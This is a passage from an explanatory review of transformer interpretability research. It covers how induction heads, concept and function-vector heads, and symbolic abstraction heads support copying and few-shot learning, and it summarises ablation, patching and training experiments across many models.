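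Partial matches correspond to another classical method, Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, which averages the predictions from contexts of different lengths. D'Angelo and colleagues show that their formula is equivalent to such an average when all the match weights are equal and there is no start token. Each context length i is weighted in proportion to (exp(β) − 1)ⁱ times the number of matches of that length. The example has one match of length two and ten of length zero, since every position matches an empty context. It has six of length one, because the full match counts once for each of its two tokens. With β at 2, the prediction gives 46% of the weight to the two-token estimate, 43% to the one-token estimate and 11% to the overall frequencies.

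The circuit differs from the classical method in two ways. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing uses weights fixed in advance, whereas the circuit's weights depend on the prompt. If the full two-token context has never occurred in the prompt, its estimate gets no weight and the circuit uses only the shorter contexts, without needing a separate rule. The classical method also shortens a context only by dropping its oldest tokens, while the circuit can use a position where an older token matches but the most recent one does not.

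### What trained models learned

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on random chains of five tokens in which each token depends on the previous two. In one version of the task, they drew the next-token probabilities for each pair of tokens independently, so half matches contain no information about the current pair and add-alpha smoothing is optimal. In the other, pairs that end in the same token tend to have similar successors, so half matches are useful evidence.

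Plain counting did poorly on short sequences in the independent version. Trained models with a start token came close to the optimum by attending to full matches and to the start token. Models without one also came close, by spreading some attention over half matches. Although half matches are uninformative in this version, they can still serve as pseudo-counts, which keep the model from being too confident after one or two observations.

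On the other version, the trained models beat add-alpha smoothing at every fixed setting that D'Angelo and colleagues tried. The models also learned a larger match weight for the most recent token than for the older one, as expected, since only pairs that share their most recent token have related probabilities. A hand-built circuit with only two adjustable numbers, β₁ and β₂, did as well as the fully trained models, which is good evidence that the formula describes most of what those models learned. A standard transformer with multilayer perceptrons performed about as well and showed the same attention patterns.

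This comparison used only forms of add-alpha smoothing as baselines, so it does not show that transformers would beat a well-tuned Jelinek-Mercer model. It also covered only tiny vocabularies and two-layer models, and D'Angelo and colleagues leave larger models and natural text to future work. In models trained on text, overlapping tokens seem to explain only part of where heads attend. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that a rule choosing the earlier occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens agrees with the heads about half the time. It's hard to say how meaningful that figure is, because the study did not measure how common poorly matching occurrences were among the candidates.

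### Matching by meaning

Induction heads may respond to meaning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that, in large models, these heads can complete a pattern whose parts are only similar to what came before. Suppose a prompt contains "The dog sleeps" and then the start of a French version, "Le chien". A head at "chien" could match it to "dog" by meaning, attend to the next word, "sleeps", and make "dort" more likely.

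They found heads that behave roughly like this in their model with 13 billion weights. One was the head with the low copying score. When the model read the same text in English, French and German, this head's attention moved through the earlier version more or less word by word, and jumped around where the languages differ in word order or in the number of tokens per word.

Another head matched categories. Olsson and colleagues wrote lines of two words and a numerical label that depended on the words' categories, such as a month followed by an animal. At the label for "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same form, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. Spreading attention evenly over the earlier labels would have put about 25% there, because there were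 four kinds of line in random order.

Both heads also copied random sequences in the usual way. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same operation might account for both abilities. If earlier layers have given "dog" and "chien" similar vectors, a head that compares vectors will match the two words without any change to the head. This remained a hypothesis because they could not trace the weights in a model of that size. A few chosen heads also don't show how common such matching is.

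### Separate heads for tokens and concepts

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from four language models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. It uses the fact that many words consist of several tokens. "Waxwing", for example, might be "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time should help to predict "w" at the first step but do little for "ax", while a head that carries the meaning of the whole word should help with "ax" too.

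To find such heads, they wrote prompts containing a string of random tokens, a word of this kind, and then the same random tokens again. They made a second version of each prompt with different tokens in the first half, which left nothing to copy. They took each head's output from just before the word was due to repeat in the first version, inserted it into the second, and measured how much it raised the probability of the word's second token. To find heads that copy single tokens, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the probability of the first one.

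The two searches found mostly different heads. When the next word should be "windowpane", the token heads attended to its first piece, "window", and the concept heads attended to its last, "ane". This fits earlier findings that models gather information about a word at its final token. The concept heads do not seem to carry several arbitrary tokens at once. When the word was a random string, even the most effective heads had at most a third as much influence on its second token.

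Feucht and colleagues then used ablation to test what the heads do. They gave the models a list of ten words and the start of a parallel list, which could hold translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but still managed those three tasks. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads is enough. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia. The split was also weaker for single-token words.

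When Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and prompted it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. After the same treatment, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression.

The concept heads' outputs also appear to be largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated a word from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

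By the end of training, the two abilities depend mainly on different heads, which complicates the idea that the same heads do both jobs. Feucht and colleagues did find a few heads that attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had also been strong token heads earlier in training. That would fit a common origin for the two kinds of head, but the pattern was less clear in Pythia.

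### Where the similarities come from

Exact matching needs no knowledge of how tokens are related. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, under idealised training, their simplified transformer will always treat all tokens alike if two conditions hold. Swapping any two tokens throughout the training data must leave the data's statistics unchanged, as it does for their random chains, and the initial weights must also treat all tokens alike. In the table of scores that a head uses to compare tokens, every token then has the same score with itself, and all pairs of different tokens share another score. "Dog" would match "chien" no better than it matches "Tuesday". The head can learn to test whether two tokens are the same, and how much weight to give the result, but not that two different tokens are similar.

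Text does not have this symmetry. "Dog" and "chien" occur in related contexts and "Tuesday" in different ones, so training can give the first two similar vectors. Concept heads seem to read from a part of the vector where training has organised such relationships especially well. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used the weights of these heads to transform the internal vectors of Llama-2-7b, then tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. The nearest vector was the right one 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The weights of token heads instead brought out relationships between word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

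Matching by meaning therefore depends more on content than exact matching does. A head can still match "dog" with "chien" in a sentence that no one has written before, but only because the model has already learned that the two are similar or can work it out from the prompt. The model's failure on nonsense after token heads are removed is consistent with this, because a random string has no meaning for the concept heads to carry.

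Abstraction also reduces how much of the answer comes from the prompt. When a model copies a random pair such as K7 and Q2, the prompt supplies the link between them. When it translates "sleeps" as "dort", the prompt determines which word should come next, but the link between the two words usually comes from training. A defender of the retrieval account could fairly say that the model stored that link and retrieved it, but this would be much harder to argue for a random pair.

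## Whether induction heads account for few-shot learning in language models

Induction heads can copy, estimate probabilities and sometimes match related words, but this doesn't show how much of a language model's in-context learning depends on them. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most of it, even in the largest models. Later experiments support this for repeated text, but learning a task from examples seems to depend more on other heads, especially when the answer does not appear in the prompt.

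### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. This drop is given in nats because the loss uses natural logarithms. Lowering the loss by one nat multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.72, so a drop of 0.4 nats multiplies it by about 1.5, for example from 10% to 15%.

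In models with at least two layers, the gain stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and hardly changed after that. For the large models, this window came about 1% to 2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump there. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, and they did not find it in one-layer models.

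Predictions for individual tokens changed as expected if the models had learned to copy. In the first paragraph of Harry Potter, the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, became much easier to predict. "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Something else could have changed as induction heads formed and caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain it, and small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. The smeared-key experiment is better evidence, because making induction easier to learn also made the gain appear earlier. But this evidence is stronger for the phase change than for finished models, since a model could later replace one mechanism with another while its gain stayed at 0.4.

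The gain was also about the same in models of very different sizes, whereas larger models are generally much better at learning tasks from examples. This was an early hint that the gain was a poor guide to few-shot learning.

### Removing heads

A more direct test is to remove heads from a trained model. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 of these ablations. In small models without multilayer perceptrons, almost all of the gain from context appeared to come from induction heads.

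Removing most of the other heads made the gain larger. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or by copying. If an ablation damages that general knowledge, copying can contribute more at late positions, so the gain can rise even as the model gets worse.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The rating is strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with multilayer perceptrons, and medium and correlational for large models. The evidence for large models is correlational because the paper includes no ablations of full-scale models. The compute needed to test every head grows quickly with model size, since a larger model has more heads and each test takes more compute.

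Other researchers have since run ablations on larger models, with clear results for copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of this improvement. A wider group of heads, identified from the weights alone, accounted for nearly all of it. The additional heads had almost no effect individually, so tests that remove one head at a time can evidently miss heads that back each other up. Results were similar in six models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

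Induction heads also help models recall lists in order. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a 0.98 probability of following one recalled item with the next one on the list. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90.

### Large losses on labelling tasks

Recalling a list is very different from learning a task. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot learning directly in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with averages. For comparison, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

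In one task, the prompt showed sequences of four letters. The label was "Foo" if two letters alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. Guessing would give 50%. With ten examples, the models labelled this share of new sequences correctly:

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove 1% of heads at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Remove top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
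| Block the induction pattern in the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Remove 3% of heads at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Remove top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block the induction pattern in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

Crosbie and Shutova blocked the induction pattern by stopping the heads from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In the letter tasks, these tokens were labels, colons and line breaks. Blocking the pattern hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads in Llama-3-8B, and more than removing them in InternLM2-20B when 3% of heads were targeted. The heads' contribution to these tasks seems to depend heavily on which tokens they attend to.

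Another task used pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") or a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Crosbie and Shutova kept near-copies of the test pair out of the examples, so the model had to match categories of words. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled 99.4% of new pairs correctly. Removing 3% of its heads lowered this to 69.4% when they were induction heads and to 98.3% when they were chosen at random.

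They also tried standard language tasks and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate speech detection was an exception, since removing random heads did about as much harm.

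Crosbie and Shutova concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of few-shot learning, though they noted that other mechanisms could also contribute. But they tested only classification tasks, in which the possible answers appear as labels in the examples. A model can approach such a task by finding the example that resembles the new case and copying that example's label, which is close to what induction heads are known to do. The results may therefore not carry over to tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt.

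### Function-vector heads

The choice of heads is also a problem. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that removing the top induction heads also removes function-vector heads, which produce a compact representation of the task in the prompt. Adding this representation to a model's internal vectors can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

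To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model prompts with ten examples of a task and averaged each head's output across the prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompts no longer showed how inputs and answers were related. A head received a high function-vector score if inserting its average output while the model processed a shuffled prompt raised the probability of the correct answer.

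Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

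This matters when an experiment removes more than a few heads. Yin and Steinhardt first removed induction heads without regard to their function-vector scores. This lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as Crosbie and Shutova also found. They then protected the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed only other induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy now fell about as much as it did with random removal. Removing function-vector heads while protecting the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference grew with model size. These results are averages over 19 tasks that Yin and Steinhardt had not used to identify the heads.

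The drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. The two research groups therefore reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Olsson and colleagues had good evidence about falling loss, but it did not extend to few-shot learning.

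Because the experiment protects heads that score highly on both measures, it can't show whether these heads help by matching earlier tokens, by representing the task, or both. The blocking experiment by Crosbie and Shutova suggests that matching is important, but it doesn't settle the question, because a head that represents the task might gather its information from the labels in the examples, and blocking would also cut off that information.

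The way individual heads change during training suggests that induction heads and function-vector heads are related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads around step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion. Many function-vector heads had scored highly for induction earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training.

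Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered whether function-vector heads might do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as they attend to a wider variety of things. This second idea is harder to reconcile with the finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores harms few-shot learning. But the stepping-stone idea doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never scored highly for induction. Testing whether models need to learn copying first would require preventing them from learning it.

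### Training models with less reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues tried this in the training experiment described earlier, which they called Hapax after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Their early attempts failed. When they penalised models for attending to the token after an earlier match, the models learned to pick up the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of any head that began to act like an induction head, a small model developed three times as many of these heads as usual. The models developed other ways to copy as long as copying helped them predict text.

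The Hapax model received no training signal wherever copying from an earlier matching pair would give the right answer, which removed much of the reward for copying. These cases made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at copying random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The control with random positions rules out the loss of training signal as the main cause. After 5,000 steps, the control's loss on new text was 2.70, close to the ordinary model's 2.67, while the Hapax model's was 3.76. Of the ordinary model's 128 heads, 12 reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one head in the Hapax model.

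Şahin and colleagues then compared few-shot learning on two kinds of task. In extractive tasks, such as choosing the first of three words, the answer appears in the prompt. Abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital, require an answer that the model cannot copy from the question. The Hapax model was much worse than the ordinary model at most extractive tasks. But on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples each, it averaged 19.5%, almost as high as the ordinary model's 20.6%.

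Some of the tasks they classed as abstractive have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second test in which the correct answer never appeared in the examples. The Hapax model now scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
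|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Singular to plural | 63.9% | 76.6% | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% | 7.0% | 11.7% |
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 17.4% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Musician to instrument | 23.9% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Choose the first of three words (extractive) | 94.9% | 19.1% | – | – |

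The second test puts a model that copies at a disadvantage, because the correct answer never appears in the examples. If a review is positive and the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative", all five examples must be labelled "negative". A model that answers "negative" may be making reasonable use of the prompt, so the gap between 22.1% and 15.1% probably overstates the Hapax model's advantage. Tasks with many possible answers are a better comparison, because keeping the correct answer out changes little. The Hapax model did better on plurals, capitals and Spanish in both tests, so it had learned these tasks at least as well as the ordinary model, despite being much worse at copying.

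A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion weights, gave similar results. The Hapax model averaged 25.2% on the abstractive tasks and the ordinary model 23.0%. With the answer kept out, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%. The main results come from a single random seed, which sets the initial weights. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of billion-weight models with other seeds, on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and these showed the same general pattern. But all the models were weak by current standards, and stronger models might learn harder abstractive tasks in another way.

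Hapax training also did not eliminate copying, and the remaining ability might have helped with few-shot tasks. A stricter version ignored predictions that the model could make by matching similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a space before it. Copying accuracy was 89% lower than the ordinary model's, and average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%. But this version ignored 52.5% of the training tokens, so the model may also have failed to learn other things. It still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, about as many as the ordinary model, and was better at translation than both the ordinary model and the first Hapax model.

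The experiment shows that models can learn abstractive tasks with much less copying, but not that ordinary models learn them that way. Removing the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax model was less affected. Ordinary training may therefore make few-shot learning depend on the first half of the induction circuit, even though it could work another way. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and contributed more to its abstractive learning than heads with high prefix-matching scores.

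Hapax training also helps explain the phase change. In the extra runs with other seeds, the ordinary models' gain between the 50th and 500th tokens settled at 0.42 nats, close to the figure Olsson and colleagues reported. In the Hapax models, it stayed near zero at first and then became negative. Şahin and colleagues also calculated the gain for the main models using only tokens that copying could not predict. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its gain did not differ significantly from the Hapax model's, so the old measure had mostly been tracking copying. Ability on abstractive tasks developed at about the same time in both kinds of model, and in the extra runs it was below 3% until step 3,000, well after the jump.

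### Grown, looped and speech models

Other ways of building a model can make it rely more on induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models based on a design with 3 billion weights. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 during training, as the researchers repeatedly copied a block of layers and let the copies develop separately. The third, a looped model, passed its vectors through the same block of eight layers twice, so it had fewer weights.

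Growing the model also copied its induction heads. Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 strongest induction heads in the finished model back to four heads in the original layers. Ten of the 12 came from the two that were already strong before the first copying step.

Loss fell more over the course of a text in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary transformer, and these two models were also better at solving school mathematics problems from examples. Removing many induction heads hurt their few-shot learning more, but function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three models. When removing heads of one kind, Kapl and colleagues kept the top heads of the other kind, as Yin and Steinhardt had, so their results are a useful replication in new models.

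They also measured how the effects changed over a text of 4,096 tokens. Except at the very start, removing function-vector heads harmed early predictions more than removing induction heads did. The harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing and, in the grown and looped models, eventually became larger. This makes sense if the nature of a text becomes clear fairly early, while the number of earlier words and phrases a model can copy keeps increasing.

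Induction heads also seem to matter in models that process speech. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* tested SpiritLM, an adaptation of Llama-2-7B that represents both speech and text as tokens. Each prompt paired written sentences with recordings of them, and the model had to speak a new sentence. A single example improved its performance considerably, even when the new sentence shared no words with the example.

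Removing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores eliminated the benefit of the examples, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. Half of the top 50 heads for speech were also among the top 50 for text. Removing only the 25 heads specific to speech did about as much damage as removing all 50 top speech heads.

This result does not establish that induction heads are essential to a task that goes beyond copying words, because the study did not protect function-vector heads, which proved decisive in the text experiments. It also set the heads' outputs to zero instead of replacing them with averages, which can disrupt later layers by giving them unusual inputs. In addition, speech has more repetition than its words do, because each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds of sound and can recur in different words. Some of the benefit could therefore come from copying short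 pieces of sound.

### Which kinds of learning the heads explain

Induction heads are the best-supported explanation for how models repeat sequences from a prompt, and for most of the sudden fall in loss at late positions. Their role is less certain when a model must choose among labels in the examples. Removing them can reduce accuracy to chance, but some of the same heads may also represent the task.

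Induction heads explain much less about tasks such as forming plurals or naming capitals, where the examples show what to do but do not contain the answer. A circuit that finds an earlier token and copies the one after it cannot by itself produce a plural that is not in the prompt. Tests that separate induction heads from function-vector heads suggest that few-shot learning depends more on the latter, and Hapax models learned many such tasks with far less copying. Induction heads may still help ordinary models develop this ability, which is plausible given the overlap in how the two kinds of head develop during training.

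## How models apply a rule to abstract roles

If a prompt shows "K7 Q2 K7" and then begins a new item with "M5 T9", the next token under the same pattern is M5. If the example had been "K7 Q2 Q2", the next token would be T9. Researchers call these patterns ABA and ABB, where A and B are roles that any token can fill. Psychologists used similar patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

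An ordinary induction head can't solve this problem. It looks for an earlier T9 and finds none, so it has nothing to copy. If tokens recur, the head can make the answer worse. In "K7 Q2 K7 M5 Q2", the rule requires M5, but the head would favour K7 because K7 followed the earlier Q2.

Punctuation doesn't help either. If each item has a caret after its first and second tokens, the prompt ends with "M5 ^ T9 ^". The head can now match the last caret with earlier ones, but the tokens that followed those were Q2, K7 and T9, not M5, the correct answer. The example and the new item share no tokens apart from punctuation, so a model has to use the relation between the tokens in the example, which is that the third repeats the first.

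### Three stages in pretrained models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in 13 open models from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. They ran their most detailed tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, which completed 95% of new items correctly when given two examples made of random English tokens.

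They propose that the model works in three stages. In the first stage, symbol abstraction heads in early layers turn tokens into roles. At the second K7 in "K7 Q2 K7", such a head compares tokens and attends to the first K7. The value it copies represents that token's position in the example, not its identity. The head's output therefore means roughly "same as the first token", which is role A, and would be the same for any other repeated token.

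In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next role. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third token of each example and copy the role recorded there. At this point, the model has predicted the role "A" but not the token that fills it.

In later layers, retrieval heads turn the role back into a token. Their query represents role A, so they attend to M5, the token that fills that role in the new item, and copy it. These heads retrieve tokens from the prompt, not patterns from the training data.

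Symbolic induction heads appear to copy the role that earlier examples had at the position the model must fill next. Yang and colleagues tested four-token rules such as AABA and ABCB, and found that the heads' queries and keys were better explained by a token's position within its example than by the role before it. Using the previous role would have been closer to how an ordinary induction head works, since it finds its target through the previous token.

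### Changing the role but not the answer

To test this account, Yang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. They built pairs of prompts like these:

| Rule | First example | Second example | New item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | K7 Q2 K7 | R3 V8 R3 | M5 T9 | M5 |
| ABB | Q2 K7 K7 | V8 R3 R3 | T9 M5 | M5 |

The answer is M5 in both rows, and each example ends with the same token in both. A head that represents only the final token or the answer would give the same output for both prompts, so copying its output from one to the other should change nothing. A head that represents roles would represent A in the first prompt and B in the second, so copying its output from the second prompt into the first should shift the answer from M5 towards T9.

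Patching had this effect in early layers at the third token of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens of the new item, which changes the answer but not the role. Patching at the end of the prompt then had its effect in later layers. All three results match the proposed order.

They scored each head by how far patching it moved the logits of the two answers:

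score = [patched logit of T9 − patched logit of M5] − [original logit of T9 − original logit of M5].

The strongest abstraction heads scored about 0.5, and the strongest heads of the other two kinds scored about 1. A score of 1 multiplies the odds of T9 relative to M5 by about 2.7, which would not change a confident answer, so the computation seems to be spread over several heads.

Ablation showed that the model needs these heads. As Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to about zero. Removing random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, had this effect only when almost all of the model's 5,120 heads were gone.

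They also trained a simple linear classifier to tell ABA from ABB using only the heads' outputs, and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time for abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads, so part of these heads' output represents the role in much the same way whatever token fills it.

This is strong evidence for a content-independent signal, but it doesn't establish what the signal represents. With only two rules, knowing the third token's role is the same as knowing the rule. A vector that encoded "this prompt follows ABB" would pass the classifier test, and might pass the patching test, even if the model had no roles it could use in other patterns.

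### Other tasks and other models

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in two harder tasks. One used letter strings, in which the last letter might move one place forward in the alphabet, turning "i j k" into "i j l". The other used pairs of synonyms or antonyms. Llama-3.1 70B solved 99.2% of the letter problems with a forward step, 82.0% of those with a backward step, 77.0% of the synonym problems and 88.4% of the antonym problems.

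A retrieval head can't solve a letter problem by itself, because the answer may contain a letter that isn't in the new item. Multilayer perceptrons had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, so the model probably fetches a letter first and then moves it forward or backward in the alphabet.

The heads involved varied by task. Symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so the heads that mattered most for one relation tended to matter less for the other. The correlation between ABA and ABB scores was 0.54. The models seem to use the same order of stages across tasks without relying on a single set of heads for every relation.

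All four GPT-2 models did poorly on ABA and ABB. They had the other two kinds of heads but few or no abstraction heads. The nine models from the other three families had all three kinds and were almost perfect with ten examples. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and the smallest Gemma-2 model, with about 2 billion, had abstraction heads. The amount or variety of training data could also be responsible.

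The circuit can be present before a model performs well. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. The causal effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. The examples seem partly to strengthen a procedure the model already has, which fits the idea that in-context learning often locates an ability instead of creating one.

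### How these heads relate to the known kinds

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that ordinary induction heads might also complete abstract patterns, so Yang and colleagues checked whether symbolic induction heads were the same heads. Across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, the symbolic induction score and the prefix-matching score correlated at only 0.11. Yang and colleagues concluded that the two mechanisms use separate sets of heads. The low correlation is good evidence that the sets are mostly separate, but it can't rule out a few heads that do both, because most heads score close to zero on each measure.

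Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with function-vector scores. Function-vector heads mattered most for few-shot learning in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, and this result suggests that, at least here, they predict the next role. Abstraction heads seem to contribute earlier. When Yang and colleagues measured function vectors at the third token of each example instead of at the end of the prompt, the function-vector scores had a correlation of 0.47 with abstraction scores and 0.06 with symbolic induction scores.

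The 0.86 figure may overstate how general the link is. Yang and colleagues calculated both scores on ABA and ABB prompts, and both are higher for heads whose output at the end of the prompt carries the rule. Different heads might represent "name the capital", as the results for synonyms and antonyms suggest.

### When training produces roles

Varying a large language model's training data is expensive, so Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. Most shared the design of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. Each prompt contained one example and the first two tokens of a new item, such as "K7 Q2 K7 M5 T9", and the network had to predict the sixth token. The networks developed abstraction heads that attended to the expected tokens and responded to patching as abstraction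 heads in pretrained models do.

To measure how far a network relies on roles, Li and Webb used what they call the flip rate. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages should reflect the role of the third token and not its identity. Given a new ABA prompt, they then changed the vector z at the third token in every layer:

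new z = z − average(ABA) + average(ABB).

The tokens in the prompt stay the same. If the network uses the role, it should now answer T9 instead of M5. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. It depended heavily on how diverse the training data was:

| What varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | Most diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
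| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that appear in only one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100-token vocabulary) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The result for 200 examples is expected, because those networks could not complete new prompts at all. In the second row, each token appeared in only one role during training, so half of the tokens were always A and half were always B. A network could then learn a shortcut that requires no comparison between tokens, such as repeating the first token of the new item whenever the third token of the example is one of the A tokens.

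Networks trained this way still had near-perfect accuracy on new prompts that kept the same assignment of tokens to roles, so ordinary tests did not reveal that they lacked the role mechanism. Li and Webb then swapped the roles, so that the former A tokens appeared only as B and vice versa. The rule stayed the same, so the swap would not have affected a network that compared tokens. But with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on fully fixed roles failed, while networks trained on tokens that could fill either role did well.

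Networks with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every training token had a fixed role. A token-by-token shortcut presumably becomes harder to learn as the number of tokens grows, while comparing tokens is equally useful however many there are. Similarly, in models that learn regression problems from context, task diversity influences whether they recall stored tasks or fit new ones.

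Low diversity sometimes only delayed the role mechanism. Networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens had low flip rates when they first reached 95% accuracy, but these rates rose sharply with much more training. A far smaller network, with two layers and about half a million weights, already had a flip rate of 96% when it solved the 50-token task, compared with 0% for the larger network. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learned first.

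### A different way to apply the rule

The small networks reproduced only the first of the three stages. They had abstraction heads to identify the role, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads to apply it to the new item. Li and Webb found that the networks instead rotated the vector at the last position. This vector held the new item's first token in one group of directions and its second token in another. Over several layers, the network rotated these groups by an amount that depended on the rule, so that the right token ended up in the directions the output layer reads from.

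Li and Webb's test with linear classifiers supports this. They trained a classifier on prompts with one rule to predict whether the new item's first token was the answer, then tested it on prompts with the other rule. In the first five layers, the classifier always tracked the token's role, so it was always wrong on the other rule. This changed in the sixth and seventh layers, and from the eighth layer on it always tracked the correct answer.

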